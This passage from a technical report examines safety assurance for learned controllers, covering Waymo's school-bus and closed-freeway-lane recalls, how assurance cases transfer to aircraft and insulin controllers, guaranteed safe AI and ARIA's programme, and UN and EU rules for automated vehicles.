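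Waymo's monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September, three days before the first police citation. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. They installed new software on the roughly 3,000 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Field monitoring led to a specific repair in this case, although the first car was not updated until six weeks after the first event.

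The filing does not include the number of miles driven, but it can be estimated roughly from the fleet's total, which rose from about 127 million miles at the end of September to 171 million at the end of December. At that rate, the fleet drove about 30 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November. Twelve citations in that distance is about 0.4 per million miles, which is lower than Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

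But a car can break this rule only when it meets a school bus, so encounters are a better unit than miles. In January 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that means 3,000 a week, and the number was similar in the autumn, there was one citation in about 2,250 encounters. If only a tenth of those buses had their stop arms out, the rate was one citation in about 225 encounters where the rule applied. Uncited violations would raise the rate further.

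The violations continued after the repair. By early December the school district in Austin had reported 19, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes a statement on the recall in which Peña cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its cars should behave better around buses.

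On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update had corrected one cause of this kind of violation, but a remote assistant's mistake could still lead to one.

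In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the repair had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, according to its *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. At least 13 of the Austin violations happened before that month, so if NHTSA counted them all, at least 14 other incidents must have followed the repair. Waymo says in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though the schools were closed for part of that time.

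### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo began to offer freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Shortly before the launch, one of its engineering directors, Pierre Kreitmann, noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reported. Within a year, Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times:

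| Date in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of planned closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

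The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and the autumn ones from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of a later filing. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, either because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it prioritised avoiding other hazards. The June update improved recognition, changed that priority and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

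Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and the two accounts list no further entries until October. Those fourteen weeks without an entry were weak evidence that the update had worked. All 13 spring entries happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software met the same closures and made the same mistake. Three such days in about six months is roughly one every nine weeks. At that rate, and with a constant amount of freeway driving, there would be about a one-in-five chance of fourteen weeks without an entry even if the update had changed nothing.

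On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Two incidents prompted the decision, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, it noted that the incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

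Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no finished remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

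The other recall followed a collision in May. A Waymo car had stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed an update to address this on 6 November.

### Why the average barely moves

The 24 freeway entries could not have affected Waymo's 82% reduction, because that comparison excludes freeways. They would not have appeared in the federal crash reports either, because none involved a collision. *Data* notes that the federal records listed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, although Waymo's recall filing describes six entries in that city.

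Including them would have made little difference. If all 24 entries had involved an injury and been counted in the comparison, the number of injury crashes would have risen from 182 to 206, and the reduction would still have been 80%. A situation that makes up a tiny share of hundreds of millions of miles has almost no effect on the average, even if the cars handle it very badly.

An assurance case therefore needs a separate claim for closed lanes, with closures as the unit of exposure. By the 3/n rule, supporting a limit of one entry per 1,000 closures would require 3,000 different closures without an entry. The closures must be different because a hundred cars that pass the same row of cones with the same software provide little more evidence than one. Waymo's public data don't include how many closures its cars have met, so outsiders can't calculate how often the cars enter them.

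## Why does a case built for one domain not carry over to another?

Waymo's 271 million miles of driving do not show that an aircraft can taxi safely, although both systems use neural networks to interpret camera images. Each assurance case depends on six things specific to its domain: the specification, the exposure and accepted risk, the mix of operating conditions, the model of the controlled system, the fallback, and the ground truth (the true state against which engineers check the system's estimates).

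| | Taxiing aircraft | Underwater vehicle | Driverless car | Insulin controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Stay within 2 m of the centreline and on the pavement | Stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline and avoid obstacles | Avoid collisions and obey traffic rules | Keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
| Exposure and accepted risk | Taxi runs; one excursion in a million | Missions; the owner decides what risk of losing the vehicle is acceptable | Miles; fewer crashes than human drivers | Days of use; no increase in dangerously high or low glucose |
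| Conditions that matter | Light, shadows, crossings, wet tarmac | Murky water, currents, damaged fins | Traffic, weather, roadworks, school buses | Meals, exercise, illness, age, weight |
| Controlled system | One type of aircraft | One vehicle and the water around it | A car among people who react to it | A human body, different in each patient |
| Fallback | Slow down or stop | Surface or hold position | Brake or pull over | Depends on the glucose level at the time |
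| Ground truth | GPS and a surveyed runway | Sonar or acoustic beacons, because GPS doesn't work under water | Recordings and crash reports | Blood tests |

The specification is probably the easiest of these to replace, once experts have agreed on the thresholds. The accepted risk needs more care, because the same rate can produce very different numbers of violations. At an airport with a thousand taxi runs a day, one violation in a million runs happens about once every three years. An insulin controller that sets a dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. At one bad decision in a million, a single patient would experience one about every ten years, but 100,000 patients would experience about 10,500 a year in total.

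The conditions and the controlled system need new data. Two aircraft of the same type roll and brake in much the same way, so measurements from one airport are useful at the next. A driverless car shares the road with people who may change their behaviour because of it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only in the same operating domain. Even there, the figure may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. ("Probably" means about 63% confidence here. For 95%, the car would need 3 million miles.)

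### An insulin controller in two parts

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor on the body measures glucose, a prediction algorithm forecasts it, a control algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers the dose. Both low and high glucose are dangerous.

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents an assurance case template for medical devices that use a neural network to predict glucose. The top claim is that the whole controller is safe and effective while it treats the patient. Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the control algorithm doses safely, assuming the glucose predictions are accurate, and the second is that the network's predictions are good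 enough.

This split lets engineers examine the dosing algorithm by conventional methods, without reasoning about a neural network. The same split would apply to the taxiing aircraft of Asaadi and colleagues, because its network estimates a position and a conventional controller steers by it. But the argument's two parts support the top claim only if "accurate" means the same thing in both, and the insulin example shows how easily the meanings can differ.

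Bagheri and colleagues trained a small network on data from simulated patients to forecast glucose up to 30 minutes ahead. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 3.03 mg/dL, well below their limit of 12. They then used formal verification to check whether the network had learned basic physiology, for example that a large meal raises glucose and insulin lowers it. When they used thresholds from the medical literature and the full range of inputs, the network violated every property they checked.

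Narrowing the inputs and adjusting the thresholds by trial and error made some properties pass. For example, the network correctly predicted a glucose level above 200 mg/dL after a meal of a certain size if all the earlier readings were exactly 180. When the readings could range from 180 to 183, the property failed, although that change is no larger than the network's typical error. A larger network passed that test but failed a property about insulin that the smaller network had passed.

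A network can have a low average error and still predict badly at dangerous moments, because those moments are rare in the data. Only 0.11% of the simulated glucose readings were too low. If the network were wrong by 60 mg/dL on all of those and perfect on the rest, its typical error would be only 2.0 mg/dL. A dosing algorithm that relied on such predictions could give insulin to a patient whose glucose was already dangerously low. The assumption that joins the two parts therefore has to limit the errors at low glucose separately.

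### When the domain is one patient

In the template, Bagheri and colleagues mark each context that the developer must fill in for either an individual patient or a population. Insulin sensitivity and the right thresholds vary from person to person, so a case that is valid for one patient can be wrong for another with the same device.

A case for an individual patient can't rest on that person's record alone, because showing with 95% confidence that dangerously low glucose occurs on at most one day in a thousand would take 3,000 days without an occurrence, or more than eight years. The developer therefore has to use evidence from other people and argue that the patient resembles them. In this example, the evidence came from 20 virtual patients, after the team removed ten whose data included impossible negative glucose values. None of the virtual patients was elderly or weighed more than 118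 kilograms, and the data did not include exercise.

The device's fallback also depends on the patient's condition. The requirements include suspending insulin if glucose falls below a threshold or the predictor forecasts that it will. They also require the controller to "interrupt in a safe way" when it can't guarantee trustworthy control. The aircraft could do this simply by braking. Stopping the pump is right when a patient's glucose is low, although the insulin already in the body continues to act. But if the patient has just eaten a large meal, stopping it lets glucose climb, because the body produces little insulin of its own.

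If the sensor has failed, the controller may be unable to distinguish these two situations. The same problem arises for the aircraft in fog, when its side of the centreline cannot be determined, but here even doing nothing can be harmful. A fixed background dose and an alarm might be a reasonable fallback, but the right dose and how long it remains safe would depend on the patient. An assurance case copied from a vehicle, in which the argument ends once the vehicle has stopped, would not address this.

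### When the mix of conditions changes

A violation rate can fail to transfer even when the aircraft, the network and the specification stay the same. Suppose that the taxiing aircraft leaves the runway in 1 of a million runs in clear weather and in 50 of a million in poor visibility. (These figures are invented.) Its overall rate R is the average of the two rates r, weighted by the share w of runs in each condition:

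R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

| Airport | Share of runs in poor visibility | Excursions per million runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desert | 1% | 1.5 |
| Test airport | 5% | 3.5 |
| Coast | 30% | 15.7 |

An aircraft that meets a limit of five excursions per million runs at the test airport would exceed it threefold on the coast.

Engineers can calculate the violation rate at the coastal airport without taxiing there, by reweighting the results from the test airport to match how often each condition occurs on the coast. This works if the violation rate in each condition is the same at both airports, and if every condition on the coast also occurs in the test data. Waymo reweights in the same way when it adjusts human crash rates for location.

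The rates can differ between airports because a label such as "poor visibility" covers several conditions. Suppose that at the test airport it meant haze nine times out of ten and fog otherwise, with 10 excursions per million runs in haze and 410 in fog. These average to the 50 used above. If half of the poor visibility on the coast is fog, the average there is 210, and the overall rate is 64 per million, four times the reweighted figure. Treating haze and fog as separate conditions would correct this, but the engineers first have to know that the difference matters. Each division also leaves fewer test runs per condition, which makes the estimates less certain.

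Reweighting can't cover a condition that never occurred in the tests. The method weights each old result by the new share of its condition divided by the old share, and if it never snows at the test airport, the old share for snow is zero. If 2% of the coastal runs take place in snow, the test data alone can't rule out that all of those runs end in an excursion, which would add 20,000 excursions per million runs. The engineers can collect data in snow, calculate a limit on the excursion rate from a model that covers snow, or forbid taxiing in snow.

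### What engineers can reuse

Bagheri and colleagues adapted the structure of their argument from general guidance for machine learning in autonomous systems and an existing pattern for physical systems with neural networks. Statistical methods also transfer between domains. The 3/n rule works for patient-days as well as for taxi runs, if the days are independent. Wan and colleagues' theorem about monitors applies to an insulin pump that has a valid monitor and a fallback, because the proof doesn't depend on what the actions are.

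As a rough guide, anything with a unit has to be worked out again for a new domain, including thresholds in metres or mg/dL, sensor errors, braking distances and measured rates. Monitors that engineers fitted to data also have to be rebuilt. Asaadi and colleagues, for example, built their assurance measure from simulated runs in the same set of environments that supplied the network's training and test data. A team at another airport could reuse the design but would have to estimate the probabilities again.

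### Controllers without a fixed task

Each of the four systems in the table has one job. Some newer controllers use foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data that can interpret scenes and follow instructions in ordinary language. A household robot with such a controller might fetch medicine and clear the kitchen on the same day, and its owner may think of a new task tomorrow. "Don't bump into people" applies to all of these tasks, but whether throwing away a handwritten note is a violation depends on the note and the owner. The mix of tasks also isn't fixed, so there are no stable weights for calculating an overall violation rate.

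Guarantees about such systems may also have mathematical limits. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) identifies an obstacle to guarantees that cover every goal a general agent might receive. Its method instead certifies the agent's implied model of the world only for the steps in which the agent performs well.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for learned controllers in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They argue that a model's good benchmark score doesn't show that the vehicle containing it will behave correctly, because information can be lost or distorted at each stage between the sensors and the motors. In their design, the foundation model helps turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, which explicitly describes the objects in the scene, their properties and their relationships. Other software reasons about this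 description, and the foundation model doesn't control the vehicle directly. A Simplex monitor can hand control to a verified fallback.

Each component also has a contract that specifies the conditions it needs and what it delivers under them. A component that reports a pedestrian, for instance, should also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which the report is reliable. If a new version of the foundation model satisfies the same contracts, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again. They still need evidence that the new version satisfies them, and for a perception component, much of that evidence has to come from new tests.

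This design is promising for requirements that are the same in every task, such as keeping a minimum distance from people, but it does much less for the handwritten note. Even the physical requirements depend on a correct description of the scene. If a drone's perception system leaves a cable out of the description, a landing that hits the cable can still pass every later check. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify the translation from sensor data to symbols as well, but they say that such descriptions are often incomplete in open surroundings.

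The contracts also include the operating domain among the conditions that each component needs. The fallback still depends on the machine. Zheng and colleagues mention emergency braking, hovering and reduced speed, none of which obviously suits a robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general approach, called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

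They rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | Human judges' general impressions (1) | Everything that people want, in all contexts (7) |
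| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | A proved limit on the probability of failure (9) |

The aircraft's 2-metre rule would be at level 3 for specifications, which covers limited properties that engineers write by hand. The reachability proofs of Kresse and colleagues would be at level 9 for verifiers. One system can mix levels. For instance, it can have a strong model of its brakes and a weaker model of the people around it.

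People are hard to predict, so the world model can list the actions a person might take, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. When one car follows another, for example, such a model would let the car in front brake at any moment, a possibility that the proof by Kresse and colleagues left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right specification depends on the application and its context. In their driving example, the world model is a set of scenarios with particular road users, weather and times of day. Monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions about the operating domain still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over, with a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

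### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed. As of April 2025, nine teams were due to develop quantitative guarantees for particular sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to work on AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries on the British power grid.

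In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs, and widened the scope of the programme's tools from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the specialised AI needed. Dalrymple has since become technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

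Nora Ammann, the new director, describes the current plan in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (2026). The programme, which ends in late 2027, moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, with power grids, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. The original plan also aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

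ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for starting with software. Formal proofs about software have also already worked on real machines. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. But such a proof concerns what the software does, so it doesn't show that a vehicle will stay on a runway.

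### Whether the domain limit disappears

Most objections to guaranteed safe AI concern the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that accurate data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. He points out that the proofs for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software, not the physical process of landing. Better automated proof doesn't answer this objection, because the difficulty is in building the world model that a proof would rely on.

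Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model used only to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need to predict the exact temperature. Engineers can therefore make a model safe by including more possibilities than can really occur.

A more conservative model can extend a proof to new places, but it reduces performance. Suppose engineers want one model for every airport, including icy ones, and therefore assume the aircraft brakes only a quarter as hard as in the earlier braking example. To keep the same trigger, 5.9 metres from the centreline, the aircraft would have to taxi at about half the speed, even on dry runways. Some systems couldn't do anything useful under a model that covers every domain.

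Ammann accepts that the approach suits scientifically well-understood, non-chaotic areas, such as power grids and supply chains, and that it isn't promising for chatbots. She expects it to become general through many narrow applications. Her post partly answers Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment on the post, he objects that advocates discuss closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also asks for a demonstration. Ammann's programme still lists demonstrations on important real systems as work to be done.

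In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal for verifying biological safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies below Ammann's post that he was proposing only that a DNA synthesis machine refuse any sequence that isn't on an approved list, not that it work out which sequences are safe. This is much easier to verify, but a committee of biologists would have to decide which sequences to approve, and the proof would not protect against their mistakes.

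The same thing happens with the taxiing aircraft. Suppose that a verifier proves that it never leaves the pavement in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the proof guarantees safety over n real steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a five-minute run of 900 steps and a target of one excursion in a million runs, ε can be at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 2.7 billion independent steps without a model error. That is 3 million runs, the same number needed to test the aircraft without a model.

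So the approach still limits the case to one domain, but the limit now comes from the world model. This has advantages. Evidence about the model can come from any controller, including human pilots, as long as the data cover the situations the new controller will encounter. The evidence remains valid when the developer updates the network. Some of the evidence can come from physics, which holds at every airport. For insulin, physics contributes less, because the model also needs facts about the patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic.

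The domain limit would matter less if a good model of each new domain were easy to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisions agents that learn such models from experience and verify them as they go. It cites research in which engineers can measure a learned model's error, but they would have to measure it again in new conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. Accurate predictions aren't enough either, as the insulin network illustrates. Yu (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a survey of the field in *Towards Safe World Models*.

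Language models can already write world models quickly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on turning descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, and compared the results with reference models that the researchers had written. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. The most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain.

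Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two good models can divide up the same situation differently. The language models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the results worse. But a verifier could have produced a valid proof from any of the 134, including those that described a different game. Someone who knows the game would have to find the error. Finding such an error in a model of an aircraft or a patient takes a domain expert and measurements from that domain.

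## What do certification rules now ask of learned controllers?

Developers write assurance cases largely to persuade regulators, so much of what goes into them depends on the approval rules. Road, air and medical regulators differ on whether to require a case, whether to set a violation rate, what to monitor in service and what to do after an update.

| | UN road rules | EU road rules | Civil aviation | US medical devices |
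| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety case | Required | Required in substance, as a "safety concept" with supporting arguments | Not usually; applicants show that they meet detailed requirements | Not usually, but recommended for infusion pumps |
| Numerical rate | No general one | A suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which manufacturers may replace | For failures of aircraft functions, but not for software | For some devices, such as certain glucose sensors |
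| Monitoring in service | Critical and significant occurrences | Safety-relevant incidents, with a log of listed events on each vehicle | Accidents, failures and defects | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| After an update | The authority checks whether the approval still holds | The same, with an identification number for the approved software | Major design changes need approval | Significant changes need a new review unless an approved plan covers them |

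### One set of road rules under two treaties

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The two sets have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties, so they take effect in different ways.

Twelve parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and the European Union, established Global Technical Regulation 26 by consensus on 24 June, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and that a party that can't must tell the forum why.

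UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. As of early December 2026 it is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving the parties to the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. It won't apply in countries that have objected or have given notice that they won't apply it from that date. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives the British government's estimate of early 2027, which fits this timetable. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, which doesn't fit it.

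The United States is a party only to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The revised guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and driving through work zones, all of which relate to Waymo's recent violations.

### A safety case without a set rate

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must show that it has identified the hazards, dealt with them and tested the system enough for its intended use. Any remaining risk must be below an unreasonable level. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they find the evidence unconvincing.

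Three other requirements support the case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes them:

- The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for managing safety from development through to service. Auditors check it.
- The manufacturer must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
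- Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report critical and significant occurrences.

The audit assesses the release procedure, which a test of one software version can't do. More thorough testing of Waymo's August 2025 release might have caught the school-bus fault, but only a sound release procedure gives any assurance about the next release.

The rules set no general limit on crashes or violations per mile or per hour. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The Department for Transport reports that, as a general standard, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

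Manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide what the standard means. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they determine and apply it. The passage would allow several approaches, with no presumption that any one is better.

The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that tired, drunk or distracted people drive a tenth of all miles and crash six times as often as careful drivers. The average crash rate is 1.5 times the careful driver's rate, so Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would imply about 2.5 for careful drivers. If the impaired drivers instead crash eleven times as often, the careful driver's rate is about 1.9. A car with 2.2 injury crashes per million miles would meet the standard under the first assumption and fail it under the second. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well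 below both thresholds.

### Behaviour or statistics

The British government is consulting on the same standard, "careful and competent", for its own authorisation scheme. The Department for Transport reports that some people thought it too low for machines, while industry respondents objected that a higher standard would be neither realistic nor measurable. The chosen standard may also be hard to measure, because participants in public workshops often found it ambiguous and tended to describe it in terms of behaviour instead of statistics or outcomes.

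The advantage of a behavioural standard is that Waymo couldn't use its low injury rate to excuse passing school buses with their red lights flashing. A careful driver stops for those buses, however few crashes that driver has had. British law combines the two approaches. The government must frame its safety principles so that automated vehicles match careful and competent drivers and also make the roads safer overall, and it must assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

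Without a set rate, much depends on the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and under the 1958 agreement, approval in one country matters in others. The forum's members are trying to reduce such differences through workshops on applying the rules and a guidance document, whose draft was completed on 13 November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists both. China is preparing national rules that build on the global regulation with more detailed provisions.

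### What the UN forum has still to settle

The members have extended the working group's mandate by three years. One question is which measurements give useful warning of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested possible safety indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human drivers. Comparing one crash with one stretch of normal driving by distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Comparing them by the time left before a collision would do so about 83% of the time.

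Those results are useful for crashes like the ones in the study, but they don't help with a car that keeps a safe distance from traffic while driving into a closed lane.

Another question is how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network performs the whole driving task. Engineers can't split the safety argument for such a system as they can for the taxiing aircraft, because an end-to-end network may have no position estimate to check. In its October 2026 proposal, Japan also says it is hard to reproduce such a system's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the issues and then discussing requirements before amending the rules.

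Britain has raised questions about remote support, including how a car should behave if it expects help and doesn't get it. The remote assistant's mistake in Austin suggests that the rules also need to cover incorrect help.

Some definitions are still undecided. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already requires systems to handle animal behaviour, but the group agreed to consider the proposal further.

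### The European Union's 10⁻⁷

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points or park themselves. It gives a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but only in a footnote to its performance requirements.

Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of technology. The footnote adds that 10⁻⁷ "could be considered" as an indicative overall criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use other measures and methods if they can show that the risk is no greater than in comparable transport. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change this annex,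 so the figure remains a suggestion.

The suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is quite demanding for a car in ordinary traffic. At an average of 25 miles per hour, it equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the death rate for human drivers in the United States that Kalra and Paddock used. A shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour could meet the same limit with one death per 100 million miles, so the limit is more lenient per mile for slower vehicles.

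Supporting the figure by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Under the rules in force since 2022, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year in the EU. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach that total. Since the criterion is meant for market introduction, most of the evidence has to come from sources such as simulations and tests of individual scenarios.

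The regulation's second requirement may matter more than the footnote. The manufacturer has to show that its system is no riskier than a manually driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The objects and events that the system may have to handle include roadworks, emergency vehicles and police officers. A very good average would not make up for poor performance at lane closures. A human rate to compare with is hard to find, because a driver who enters a closed lane and leaves it without a crash usually does not appear in any statistics.

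### Numbers for a single manoeuvre

The EU rules do set firm numbers for how a vehicle must respond in particular situations. If another vehicle cuts in front of it, for example, the automated vehicle has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than a certain limit. The limits in the regulation follow this formula:

t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, β is the maximum braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For an ordinary car, the regulation assumes that β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds for the car and 3.63 seconds for a bus with standing passengers, which can't brake as hard without hurting them. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least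 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

The European Commission requires vehicles to meet these limits in all environmental conditions. On a snowy road where the tyres allow a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, a car closing at 60 km/h would need about 3 seconds' warning to brake in time. To comply by braking, it would have to drive more slowly in snow, or the manufacturer would have to exclude snow from the operating domain.

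Passing such a test is only weak evidence of how often the vehicle would fail. A car that fails in one cut-in out of fifty has an 82% chance of passing ten independent tests. The test can rule out a controller that can't perform the manoeuvre at all, but it can't show that a network will recognise every vehicle in every kind of light.

The March 2026 amendment goes further for cars that park themselves, requiring them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. Low speeds make this more realistic. The cars may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer has to choose a maximum speed that suits the car park. With the same braking figures as above, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. A manufacturer can rely less on the network by making the car drive slowly wherever a child could step out from behind a pillar.

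The amendment sets the safety requirements manufacturers must meet before they can sell self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests, which place the smallest person the car is meant to detect behind a curve, on a ramp and in the parking space. These tests can't show that the violation rate is zero, for the same reason that a run of successful cut-ins can't.

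### What European vehicles record, and what happens when they change

European rules require each vehicle to record certain events, including detected collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and stops that the system makes to reduce risk. Each record must identify the software that was running, so engineers can calculate separate event rates for each version, which they can't do from Waymo's public figures.

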